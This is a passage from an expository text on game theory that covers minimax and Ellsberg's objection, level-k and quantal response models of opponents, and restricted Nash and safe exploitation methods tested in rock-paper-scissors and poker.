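Ge and colleagues look for conditions under which a player can secure her equal share. If the other players all use the same fixed strategy, she can copy it, and symmetry then gives her 0 on average. To copy it she has to find out what it is, so she needs a model of her opponents. This also works only if the others don't adjust their play to hurt her. Two opponents who always vote together for whichever option she is less likely to pick take at least half a point a round from her.

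If her opponents play differently from each other, she may be unable to get an equal share even if they never change and she knows what they will do. Jin's *Beyond Equilibrium Learning* illustrates this with a three-player vote in which the minority wins. Suppose the odd one out wins a point and the other two lose half a point each. If one opponent always votes 0 and the other always votes 1, then whatever she does, she votes with one of them and loses half a point.

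These are worst cases. Ge and colleagues point out that programs with little theory behind them have reached expert level or better at six-player poker, four-player mahjong and seven-player Diplomacy. But when the researchers tested the general training methods behind such programs on two simple symmetric games, the methods could fail to secure an equal share even in favourable conditions.

### The reluctant duellist

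Equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games, but the usual argument for caring so much about safety assumes a capable opponent. *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives this argument. Suppose Row believes that Column will correctly anticipate her strategy and respond optimally. Then she must also believe that no strategy will earn her more than the value of the game, because Column can always hold her to that value. Her security strategy earns at least the value, so she can't expect to do better with any other strategy.

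If she doubts that Column is so capable, the argument fails. Daniel Ellsberg made this objection in a 1956 article, "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist". The title suggests someone who would rather not fight and mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. According to Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, Ellsberg was almost obsessed with how awkwardly game theory and economics dealt with uncertainty.

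In some games the objection makes no difference. In one described in a column from the American Mathematical Society, a woman and a man each call heads or tails. She wins a dollar from him if both call heads, he wins a dollar from her if both call tails, and otherwise no money changes hands. She is a dollar better off with heads whatever he calls, and he is a dollar better off with tails whatever she calls, so nobody wins anything. According to the column, the logic is hard to fault, though Ellsberg complained that the outcome was dull.

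A belief about the opponent makes a large difference in the version of matching pennies with Gamble. Suppose Row thinks that Column shows heads 80% of the time. Tossing a coin, her equilibrium strategy, earns 0 on average, always showing heads earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and gambling earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. A rational player with that belief should gamble. The equilibrium strategy would protect her against play she doesn't expect, but given her belief it would earn one point less per round on average.

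One defence of playing a security strategy is that a player may have no belief about how her opponent will play. Rothe distinguishes risk, where a player knows the probabilities, from true uncertainty, where she doesn't. A player who knows only that her opponent may not maximise his payoff faces true uncertainty. Rothe argues that if she dislikes uncertainty, she should play her security strategy, as long as she has neither a theory of how irrational people play nor any regularity in their behaviour to go on. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on her attitude to uncertainty and no longer applies once she learns something about him.

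In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) defend equilibrium play differently from Aumann and Brandenburger, who derived it from what the players know about each other's beliefs and rationality. Brandl and Brandt impose two conditions on rules that pick out a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the whole game and in every smaller game made by removing actions from it.

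Brandl and Brandt's rationality condition requires that a single belief about the opponent make all of a player's plausible actions best responses. This is stricter than rationalizability, which allows a different belief to justify each action. Their inheritance condition requires that plausible actions remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones. They prove that in almost every two-player zero-sum game, only one rule for deciding which actions are plausible meets both conditions. It selects the actions that the players use with positive probability in equilibrium.

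In the game with Gamble, the conditions together allow only one conclusion, that both players may plausibly show heads or tails and Row never gambles. Suppose instead that Row's plausible actions are heads and Gamble. This passes the rationality test, since both are best responses if she thinks Column will show heads exactly two-thirds of the time. But once her tails is discarded as implausible, Column does better with tails against either of her remaining actions, so only tails is plausible for him in the smaller game. By inheritance, the same is true in the full game. Discarding his heads from the full game leaves Row facing only tails, and her best reply is tails. By inheritance again, tails must be her only plausible action in the full game, which contradicts the assumption. Every other alternative fails in a similar way.

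This answers only part of Ellsberg's objection, because the theorem doesn't limit the probabilities with which a player uses her plausible actions. If Row always shows heads, she uses only plausible actions, but she is far from the equilibrium mix and Column could exploit her. In rock-paper-scissors all three throws are plausible, so the theorem doesn't rule out always playing paper against someone who favours rock.

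It does rule out Gamble, which can conflict with what a player knows. Brandl and Brandt don't need the players to know that the other is rational, but they interpret inheritance as something both players understand about each other. A man who shows heads 80% of the time out of habit may have no such understanding. If Row has good evidence of the habit, gambling earns her 0.4 a round more than always showing heads, and the theorem gives her no reason not to gamble.

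The result also depends heavily on the game being zero-sum. In Rowena and Colin's game, Brandl and Brandt find three rules that meet both conditions, one for each equilibrium, and construct another game in which no rule does. Their proof also does not extend to three or more players, who may disagree about one another, as Matt did in the example with the bet.

### What it costs never to exploit anyone

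An equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors never profits from an opponent's mistakes, so contests between programs are a good way to see what a purely safe player gives up.

Billings, who organised the first contests, distinguished "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which exploits the opponent's weaknesses but always takes some risk. Bédard-Couture and Kharma's *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* describes his two rankings. One added up each program's winning margins, and the other counted matches won, with any margin of up to 50 throws in 1,000 treated as a tie. A random player would tie roughly 95% of its matches and almost never win one, because its margin over 1,000 throws has a standard deviation of about 26.

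Lanctot and colleagues later ran a round-robin among 43 of these programs, and the random player came 27th by average score. They also ranked the programs by average score minus the amount each lost to the opponent that did best against it. This ranking favors safe play, but the random player still rose only to 17th. Iocaine Powder, which won the 1999 contest according to ICGA's *Roshambo*, averaged 255 points a match and lost only about 5 to the program that did best against it. Lanctot and colleagues also trained a program with a method designed to approach equilibrium. It was hard to exploit, but its average score was not far from the random player's.

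The pattern is the same in RPS Contest, an online contest that began about a decade after the first ones. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, random programs win about half of their matches and rank near the middle of the leaderboard, while the best entries win 80% to 90%.

These figures probably exaggerate what a safe player would give up elsewhere, because 18 of the 43 programs were test programs from the first contest, including the one that always throws rock. If all the opponents had played at random, no strategy could have gained anything on average.

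A tournament also changes what the players want. If only first place counts, finishing in the middle is worth no more than finishing last. In *The Learning Approach to Games*, İşeri and Bayraktar (2026) imagine a player who faces ten opponents and can randomise perfectly. They conclude that she is very unlikely to win the tournament if she does, and that a player who wants to win would therefore avoid the equilibrium strategy. Each throw is still a two-player zero-sum game, but the tournament has many players, and an equilibrium strategy for a single throw does not guarantee anyone a share of the prize.

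## Predicting an opponent in a game played once

A player who wants more than her security level has to predict what her opponent will do. If they meet only once, she has no record of his play. She can rely on what she knows about people in general, or try to work out what a sensible person in his position would choose. Game theorists have long disagreed about how much she can predict the second way.

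### Where the belief should come from

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat probability as a person's own degree of belief. On this view, a player should form a belief about what her opponent will do and choose her best response to it. She does not need to look for an equilibrium. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they add that in a single play only her opinion about his behaviour counts.

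This makes some standard distinctions less important, because her calculation is the same whether or not the game is zero-sum, and whether she has one opponent or five. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey also observed that no standard of rationality tells a player how to arrive at her probabilities. Whether her opponent is rational, and whether he thinks she is, are empirical questions.

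Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Game theory's solutions are meant to work out what follows from it. He thought these solutions could also help players form reasonable expectations when they doubt that everyone is fully rational.

Aumann (1987) made a similar complaint in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. He wrote that Kadane and Larkey ignored the fact that a rational player must consider how the others reason about her, and so they had to rely on psychology for her beliefs. Aumann agreed with them that she should have probabilities for everything, including her opponent's choice. But his result on correlated equilibrium also needs a common prior, and he used a zero-sum game to show what can happen without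 one. The table gives Row's payoffs.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Row can guarantee 1 by choosing Top, and Column can limit her to 1 by choosing Left. But suppose Row thinks Column will choose Centre with probability two-thirds and Right with probability one-third. Her expected payoff is then 3 from Middle and 2 from Top, so she chooses Middle. Suppose also that Column thinks Row will choose Bottom with probability two-thirds and Middle with probability one-third. His expected payoff is then 3 from Centre and 2 from Left. Both players are rational, and each expects to win 3 from the other.

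Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, show what is wrong with such a pair of beliefs without assuming a common prior. Applied to Aumann's game, their argument works as follows. A bystander offers each player a side bet in which the player gives up what the safe action (Top or Left) would have earned and receives what the chosen action did earn. Row expects to gain 1, the difference between 3 and 2, and so does Column, so both should accept. But whenever Row chooses Middle or Bottom and Column chooses Centre or Right, one of them wins 7 on the bet and the other loses 11, so the bystander collects 4. Nau and McCardle prove that the outcomes at which a bystander cannot make a riskless profit from such bets are exactly those that can occur in a correlated equilibrium.

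However, the bystander profits from the two players together, and not necessarily from Row. If Row is right about Column, she wins 3 on average in the game and another 1 on the bet, and Column pays for all of it. The argument proves that the two players can't both be right, but not which of them is wrong, so it is a weak reason for Row to give up a belief she has good evidence for.

Harsanyi's point also depends on what Row knows. If she knows that Column is rational and that he expects her to be rational too, she should use that knowledge. But if she only assumes it, she may predict his play less accurately than someone who asked how people usually play. Kadane and Larkey are right that only her belief about his play matters for her choice, and Harsanyi and Aumann are right that his reasoning is evidence about what he will do. Experiments can measure how far real opponents reason about each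 other.

Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation for games*, respond to the practical complaint that nobody knows where beliefs about an opponent's moves come from. They argue that a player can work out her beliefs about his moves as she would for any other uncertain event. For instance, she can ask whether she would rather win a prize if he shows heads or if a spinner lands on a marked 60% of its dial, and adjust the 60% until she has no preference. This tells her what she believes but does not make the belief more accurate.

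### Counting steps of reasoning

The guessing game shows how far apart the two approaches can be. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so nobody should guess more than 66.7. If nobody does, nobody should guess more than 44.4. Repeating this reasoning rules out every number except 0, which is also the only equilibrium. But each step requires one more layer of belief about the others' rationality, and few people reason through many layers.

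Level-k models assume that people take only a few steps of strategic reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and the models usually assume that she picks at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and a level-k player to level k − 1. In the guessing game level 0 averages 50, so level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which is 33.3 for level 1, 22.2 for level 2 and 14.8 for level 3. In the basic version, players above level 0 never miscalculate, and their only mistake is to think that everyone else is exactly one level below them.

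Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, have each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels instead. The proportion of people at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average level. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but thinks that nobody else reasons as far as she does. She therefore gives level h a probability of f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. With that average, the model gives these guesses:

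| Level | Share of players | Average she expects | Her guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 |
| 5 or more | 2% | about 33.6 | about 22.4 |

A level-2 player, for example, thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40. The true average of this population is about 33.5. A rational player who knew the proportions would therefore guess about 22.

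The most sophisticated players in the table almost agree with her, because they overlook only the few people who think as far as they do or further. In a level-k model, extra reasoning can make a player do worse. Someone who took ten steps would guess 0.9 and have almost no chance of winning against this population.

For *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play the game. In the two-thirds version, the first guesses averaged just under 37, so the winning number was around 24 or 25. Nobody guessed 0, and about one in ten guessed more than 67, which is higher than two-thirds of the average can ever be. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the same game with 19,196 entrants. Their average was about 33, so the winning number was about 22. A guess of 22 would have been close both times, while the equilibrium guess of 0 would have missed by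 more than 20.

This is not an independent test of 1.5, since Camerer, Ho and Chong chose that value to fit experiments that included guessing games. The *Politiken* guesses had one peak at 33.3 and a smaller one at 22.2. Level-k predicts the second peak, but the cognitive hierarchy would put it at 26.7. The hierarchy seems to describe the average guess better than it describes how individuals reason, but a player who wants to win needs to predict only the average.

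With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess. Two-thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two guesses, so the lower guess is always closer to it and 0 can't lose. When Grosskopf and Nagel tried this version, 90% of their subjects still chose a number above 0. A rational player therefore shouldn't assume that her opponents have noticed even a dominant choice.

### When his payoffs are unknown too

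A player can't predict her opponent's choice from his depth of reasoning alone if she doesn't know what he wants. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, suggest that she put probabilities on everything she doesn't know about him, solve his decision problem for each possibility, and use the resulting distribution over his choices as her belief about what he will do.

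In their example, Daphne and Apollo make sealed bids for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. The highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Daphne thinks that Apollo is a level-1 bidder, who believes she is non-strategic. To simplify slightly, suppose he thinks a bid of a dollars beats hers with probability (a/200)^9. If the book is worth A dollars to him, he maximises (A − a) × (a/200)^9 by bidding 90% of A.

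Daphne doesn't know A, but she thinks it is between $140 and $200 and most likely near $170, with the probability falling in a straight line on either side. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. If the book is worth $175 to her, her best bid is about $156. It wins 61% of the time and earns her $11.50 on average. (Banks and colleagues print $161.67, but with these figures that bid would earn only about $10.30.)

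She may also be wrong about how Apollo decides, which Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. If she thought he would simply bid what the book was worth to him, her best bid would be about $163. If he were actually the level-1 bidder, that bid would earn her $9.40 instead of $11.50. She can allow for this by assigning a probability to each way he might decide, but Banks and colleagues admit that all these analyses take a lot of effort.

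### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

Quantal response models put the error somewhere else. The opponent compares his options correctly, but he doesn't always choose the best one, and he makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In the usual version, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = e^(λ × u(a)) / [the sum of e^(λ × u(b)) over all his actions b]

where u is the expected payoff and λ measures how sensitive he is to payoffs. If λ is 0, he chooses at random. As λ grows, he comes closer and closer to always best-responding.

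This formula gives the probability that Column chooses Right in the earlier game, where Up is worth 2 if he chooses Left and −100 if he chooses Right. Column gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^λ). If λ is 3, that is 4.7%, and Up has an expected payoff of about −2.8. Up is better than the safe payoff of 1 only if λ is above 4.6. If Left gave Column 2 instead of 1, Up would be better for any λ above 2.3.

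In that game Column's payoffs don't depend on what Row does, so he needs no beliefs about her. Usually a player does need beliefs about the other, and *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) assumes that players' beliefs are correct. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the other's actual probabilities, which include the effect of the other's noise. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players instead best-respond exactly to wrong beliefs.

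Noise changes how both players behave in the modified Aumann–Maschler game of the last section. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 2, Row plays Top about 67% of the time, up from half in the Nash equilibrium, and Column plays Left about 34% of the time, up from a quarter. A rational player in Row's place who expected this should always play Top, earning an average of about 1.01 instead of 0.75.

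People do respond to their own payoffs in this way. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 25 pairs play a version of matching pennies in which Row's equilibrium strategy is always to choose Top half the time. With payoffs of 80 and 40, 48% of Row players chose Top. When Goeree and Holt raised one of Row's payoffs for Top from 80 to 320, 96% chose it. When they lowered it to 44, only 8% did. The Column players largely anticipated this, and in the 320 version 84% of them chose the action that does better against Top.

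*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game if the modeller may choose any pattern of errors. The model makes a prediction only if the modeller fixes the kind of error and the value of λ beforehand, from other games.

### Predicting games the models have not seen

A player meeting an opponent for the first time needs a model that works on a game it was not fitted to. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) tested five models on ten data sets of people playing two-player games, fitting each model to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. The models were quantal response equilibrium, level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and two that combine noise with limited reasoning. The best was a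 combined model that Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, in which players reason for a few steps and are less likely to make errors that lose them more payoff.

The winning model's parameters made little psychological sense, though, so Wright and Leyton-Brown simplified it, and a version with fewer parameters predicted even better. People seem to make both kinds of error, but a model that predicts well may still describe their thinking poorly.

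Machine learning has since revealed patterns of play that these models miss. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) trained an algorithm on data from earlier experiments and examined the games where it predicted play correctly and the economic models did not. This led them to add a single parameter for risk aversion to a level-1 model, which improved its predictions considerably.

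Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected a much larger dataset of more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on this data predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioural theories. Using an interpretable version of the network, they found that people's ability to best-respond and to reason about others depends on how complicated the game is. A player who uses a λ or τ estimated from simple games will therefore probably overrate her opponents in complicated ones.

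A neural network of this kind needs data from similar games. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tried to avoid this requirement. They gave language models instructions based on theory, tuned them on human play in a few related games and had them predict play in 1,500 games drawn from a set of 883,320 new ones. On average, the tuned models predicted people's first choices better than a cognitive hierarchy model, equilibrium theory or the same language models without the tuning. Of these tests, this one is closest to the position of a player in an unfamiliar game, although the new games were still related to those used for tuning.

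### Where the predictions fail

All the level models depend on what level 0 does, and in an unfamiliar game the modeller has to guess. Picking at random is a natural assumption when the options are numbers from 0 to 100, but less so when the options have labels and one of them stands out. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, had people play three kinds of game with the same labelled options. Some players wanted to match their partners, some wanted to differ and some were hiding from a seeker. If level 0 responds only to the labels, it should behave the same way in all three games, but the players' choices were not consistent with this.

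Predictions that work for a population can also be useless for a particular person. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's levels in the two. Knowing that Ann reasoned further than Bob in one family didn't help to predict who would reason further in the other. This matters little in the guessing game, where a player needs to predict only the average of a crowd. Against a single opponent, she should use the share of the population at each level as the probability that he is at that level, and not try to settle on one.

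Experience changes the numbers as well. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and their guesses fell towards 0. Some groups guess lower even in the first round. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average was about 19 and the winning number was 13, so a player who relied on the usual 1.5 steps would have guessed 9 too high. Before using that figure, she should ask whether her opponents are likely to have seen the game before.

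Opponents are hardest to predict when they are also trying to predict the player. In *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) changed what players of the guessing game believed about their opponents' sophistication, and the players' guesses changed too. A person's level of reasoning therefore depends partly on whom he thinks he is facing, so a player with a reputation for cleverness may meet deeper reasoning than she would expect from the averages.

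If enough of the others use the same model as she does, the model's advice changes. Suppose that a proportion s of the players know the cognitive hierarchy's shares and also know s, while the rest behave as in the table. The informed players' guess, x, must be two-thirds of an average that includes x itself, so x = (2/3) × [(1 − s) × 33.5 + s × x]. If 10% of the players are informed, x is about 21.5. It is about 17 if half of them are, and 5.6 if 90% are. It reaches 0, the equilibrium, only when everyone is informed. Harsanyi's advice is therefore right when everyone follows it, but it is not even roughly right until nearly everyone does.

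Misjudging the others by one step in the guessing game moves the best guess by only a few points, but errors matter more in rock-paper-scissors. If level 0 favours rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. A player who is sure that her opponent is at level 1 will play scissors. She wins if she is right, ties if he is one step deeper than she thought, and loses if he is two steps deeper.

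## Exploiting a predicted weakness while limiting the risk

A player with a prediction can trust it partly, by moving part of the way from her equilibrium strategy towards the best response to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, her exploitability measures the risk she takes, and some ways of moving win her much more than others for the same risk.

### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose she believes she is facing the rock-lover from earlier, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Let r, p and s be her own probabilities. Against him, rock breaks even on average, paper wins 0.25 a throw and scissors loses 0.25, so her expected gain is (p − s)/4. If her opponent instead knows her probabilities, he can gain r − s by throwing paper, p − r by throwing scissors, or s − p by throwing rock. Her exploitability, e, is the largest of the three.

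Since p − s is the sum of p − r and r − s, each of which is at most e, p − s is at most 2e and her gain is at most e/2. She reaches that limit by playing rock 1/3 of the time, paper 1/3 + e and scissors 1/3 − e. This works until e is 1/3, when she no longer plays scissors. After that she can only replace rock with paper. Her total gain is then (1 + e)/8, so each extra unit of risk adds 1/8 instead of 1/2.

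Playing paper with probability e and the equilibrium mix otherwise can also lose up to e per game on average, but it wins only e/4 against the predicted opponent.

| Exploitability | Best strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Its gain | Gain from mixing paper with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333, 0.433, 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1/3 | 0.333, 0.667, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
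| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Mixing does worse because it reduces the probability of rock and scissors equally, although scissors is her worst throw and she loses nothing on average by throwing rock. The better strategy takes all of paper's extra probability from scissors. The opponent can then win on average with paper as well as with scissors, but he can make only one throw at a time, so the second weakness doesn't add to her exploitability.

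### Restricted Nash response

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can find the best strategy for a given risk by hand. McCracken and Bowling proposed in 2004 that players in any game should choose the most profitable strategy among those that can lose no more than a set amount. Their way of computing it was too slow for games much bigger than rock-paper-scissors. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a method that works in poker, called the restricted Nash response.

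The player starts with a model of her opponent and a probability, p, that he will follow it. She then imagines a modified game that begins with a chance move. With probability p the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise he can play as he likes. He sees the outcome of the chance move, but she doesn't. Her strategy in an equilibrium of this game is the restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

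This strategy maximises p times her gain against the model minus (1 − p) times her exploitability. Any strategy that gained more against the model without being more exploitable would score higher. So no equally safe strategy can exploit the model better, as Johanson and colleagues prove.

Against the rock-lover, the first third of a unit of risk earns half a point per unit, so it is worth taking only if p/2 > 1 − p, or p > 2/3. The remaining two-thirds earns an eighth of a point per unit and is worth taking only if p > 8/9. At 75% confidence, the restricted response is therefore to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. Always playing paper at that confidence would lose an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points per throw.

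Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two private cards, the two share five more, and bets are fixed in size. The game has about 10^18 states, so they computed strategies for a simplified version and played them in the full one. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

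They computed approximate best responses to seven poker programs, typically after watching 5 million hands of each. They then computed restricted responses to the same programs, choosing p so that each response could lose at most about 100 a hand. They also had a near-equilibrium program that didn't model its opponents. The table shows the results against three of the targets. The averages cover all seven programs and the near-equilibrium one.

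| Target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |

Each best response did very well against its target but badly against nearly every other opponent. A60 was so weak that it lost more than 2,000 a hand to its own best response, yet it beat all six best responses designed for other opponents. The restricted responses still won several times as much from weak targets as the near-equilibrium program did, and they lost little to other opponents.

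However, the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same field, and only four of the seven restricted responses did better. A restricted response aimed at the wrong opponent is usually no better than equilibrium play, so a player also needs a way to tell whom she is facing. Johanson and colleagues had a program choose among four counter-strategies during a 1,000-hand match, based on how well each was doing. When the four were restricted responses, the program won more than the near-equilibrium program, even against two opponents it had no model of. It did poorly against those two when the four were best responses.

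### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single probability p treats the whole model as equally reliable. In poker, a player may see an opponent's opening bets thousands of times and his response to a raise on the last card only once or twice. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled a slightly too aggressive program that lost at most 28 a hand to a perfect counter-strategy. When they built the model from fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable, and it could do worse than equilibrium play.

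Part of the problem was that the model had to predict the opponent's play even in situations that the data didn't cover, and there it assumed that the opponent would simply call. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were no use, because they left out many of the situations that a counter-strategy would lead the opponent into. The best data came from games against a program that never folded and called or raised at random.

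Their solution, the data-biased response, sets a separate probability in each situation that the opponent must follow the model. The player counts how often she has seen him act there. If she never has, the probability is 0 and he may do whatever hurts her most. One of their rules raises the probability in equal steps up to a maximum she chooses, which it reaches at ten observations. She then solves the modified game as before, using these probabilities. With as few as 100 or 1,000 hands of data, strategies built this way won only slightly more than equilibrium play, but they took on little extra risk as long as the maximum was below 1.

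Another of Johanson and Bowling's rules sets the probability to n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result for a player who is unsure of her prior beliefs but thinks they should count for no more than s observations.

The effect of s is easy to see in rock-paper-scissors, which has only one situation. Suppose half of the opponent's throws so far have been rock and a quarter each paper and scissors. If s is 1, the probability after 12 throws is 12/13, already above the 8/9 at which the player throws only paper. But somebody throwing at random gets six or more rocks in 12 throws about 18% of the time. If s is 50, she keeps to equilibrium play for the first 100 throws and doesn't throw only paper until she has seen 400. Johanson and Bowling used an s of 1 in poker without trouble, but mostly with a million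 hands of data.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All of these methods accept some expected loss if the model is wrong. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2011), Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the value of the game at risk. They disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their idea was that a player can safely risk whatever her opponent's mistakes have already given her.

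She keeps a running total, which starts at 0. Each round she plays the strategy that does best against her model among those whose exploitability is no more than the total. After seeing the opponent's action, she calculates her strategy's expected payoff against it, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the total. Her expected payoff can't fall below the value of the game by more than her strategy's exploitability, so the total never goes below 0. This means that over the whole match her expected winnings are at least what her equilibrium strategy guarantees.

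In the matching pennies game with Gamble, Column can use this rule against Row. He starts by tossing his coin. If Row gambles, he earns 0.5 on average, which he can risk in the next round. He can then show tails 75% of the time, which would lose him 0.5 on average if Row showed tails. If she gambles again, he earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 on average and has 2.25 in his account, more than enough to cover the risk of showing tails every time. If she shows tails instead, his account goes back to 0 and he goes back to tossing the coin.

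When deciding how much to risk, Column has to count his average winnings, not what he actually won. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws at random, except that whenever she has just won a point, she risks it by throwing paper. She wins the first throw a third of the time. An opponent who knows her rule then throws scissors and wins the point back, so she loses a third of a point on average over two throws.

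In rock-paper-scissors, Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule never lets her start exploiting her opponent. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the opponent gives something away only if his strategy is not a best response to one of her equilibrium strategies. Her only equilibrium strategy is the even mix, and every throw earns 0 on average against it, so her account stays at 0 and she plays at random forever, even against someone who always throws rock. This caution is justified, because he loses nothing on average by throwing rock while she plays at random, so he could be doing it to tempt her into throwing paper.

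McCracken and Bowling's 2004 method gets around this by adding a small allowance each round, such as 1/t in round t. Over 1,000 throws the allowances add up to about 7.5 points, which is the most she can expect to lose. Even a small allowance lets her start exploiting an opponent who favours rock. If she has 0.1 to risk, she will have 1.85 after three rocks in a row, which is enough to throw paper every time. But the guarantee is weaker, because her average payoff is sure to reach the value of the game only in the long run.

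The account also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. She can then safely risk anything she earns above that payoff, though a weaker starting strategy gives her a lower guarantee.

Limiting the worst case makes less sense when one player's loss isn't the other's gain. In the stag hunt, suppose a hunter expects her partner to hunt deer 80% of the time. If she hunts deer with probability d, she earns 1 + 0.6d on average if she is right and 1 − d at worst, so she gains 0.6 for each unit she risks. The worst case is that her partner hunts hare, but he has no reason to do that just to hurt her. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* presents a method for such games that takes a player's confidence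 in the prediction and the amount she is willing to risk as separate inputs.

### Programs from 2025 and 2026

Restricted responses require solving the whole game, which is impossible if the game is too big. Programs for big games look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. Earlier programs for exploiting opponents assumed that both sides would play well after that point, so they missed any later mistakes. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) instead have each player choose from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the program stops looking ahead. In the copy of the game where the opponent follows the model, his list contains only the model.

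The simplest test was Battleships on a two-by-two board with one single-square ship, against an opponent who always shot at the top-left corner last. Hiding the ship there wins every time. The earlier method had to look three of the opponent's moves ahead to find this placement. When it looked only one or two moves ahead, it won 25% of the time, the same as equilibrium play. The new method found the placement by looking one move ahead. It also found the safe corner on a five-by-five board with more than 10^50 possible sequences of play.

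Milec and colleagues also used Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker that researchers often use because they can solve it exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings, and each player gets one card and shares another over two rounds of betting. Against an opponent who played passively in the first round and folded to any bet in the second, the new method won 4.2 a hand and the old one won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents the difference was much smaller, with the new method winning 2.54 and the old one 2.48. These figures assume that the program already has a correct model of its opponent, and the opponents with late mistakes were designed to show the method at its best.

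In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to both model and exploit opponents. It first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, and then learned to move towards best responses, moving further against weaker opponents. They tested it in Leduc hold'em against 12 opponents it had not trained on, each with a bias such as calling or raising too often. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did, and it did better against 8 of the 12.

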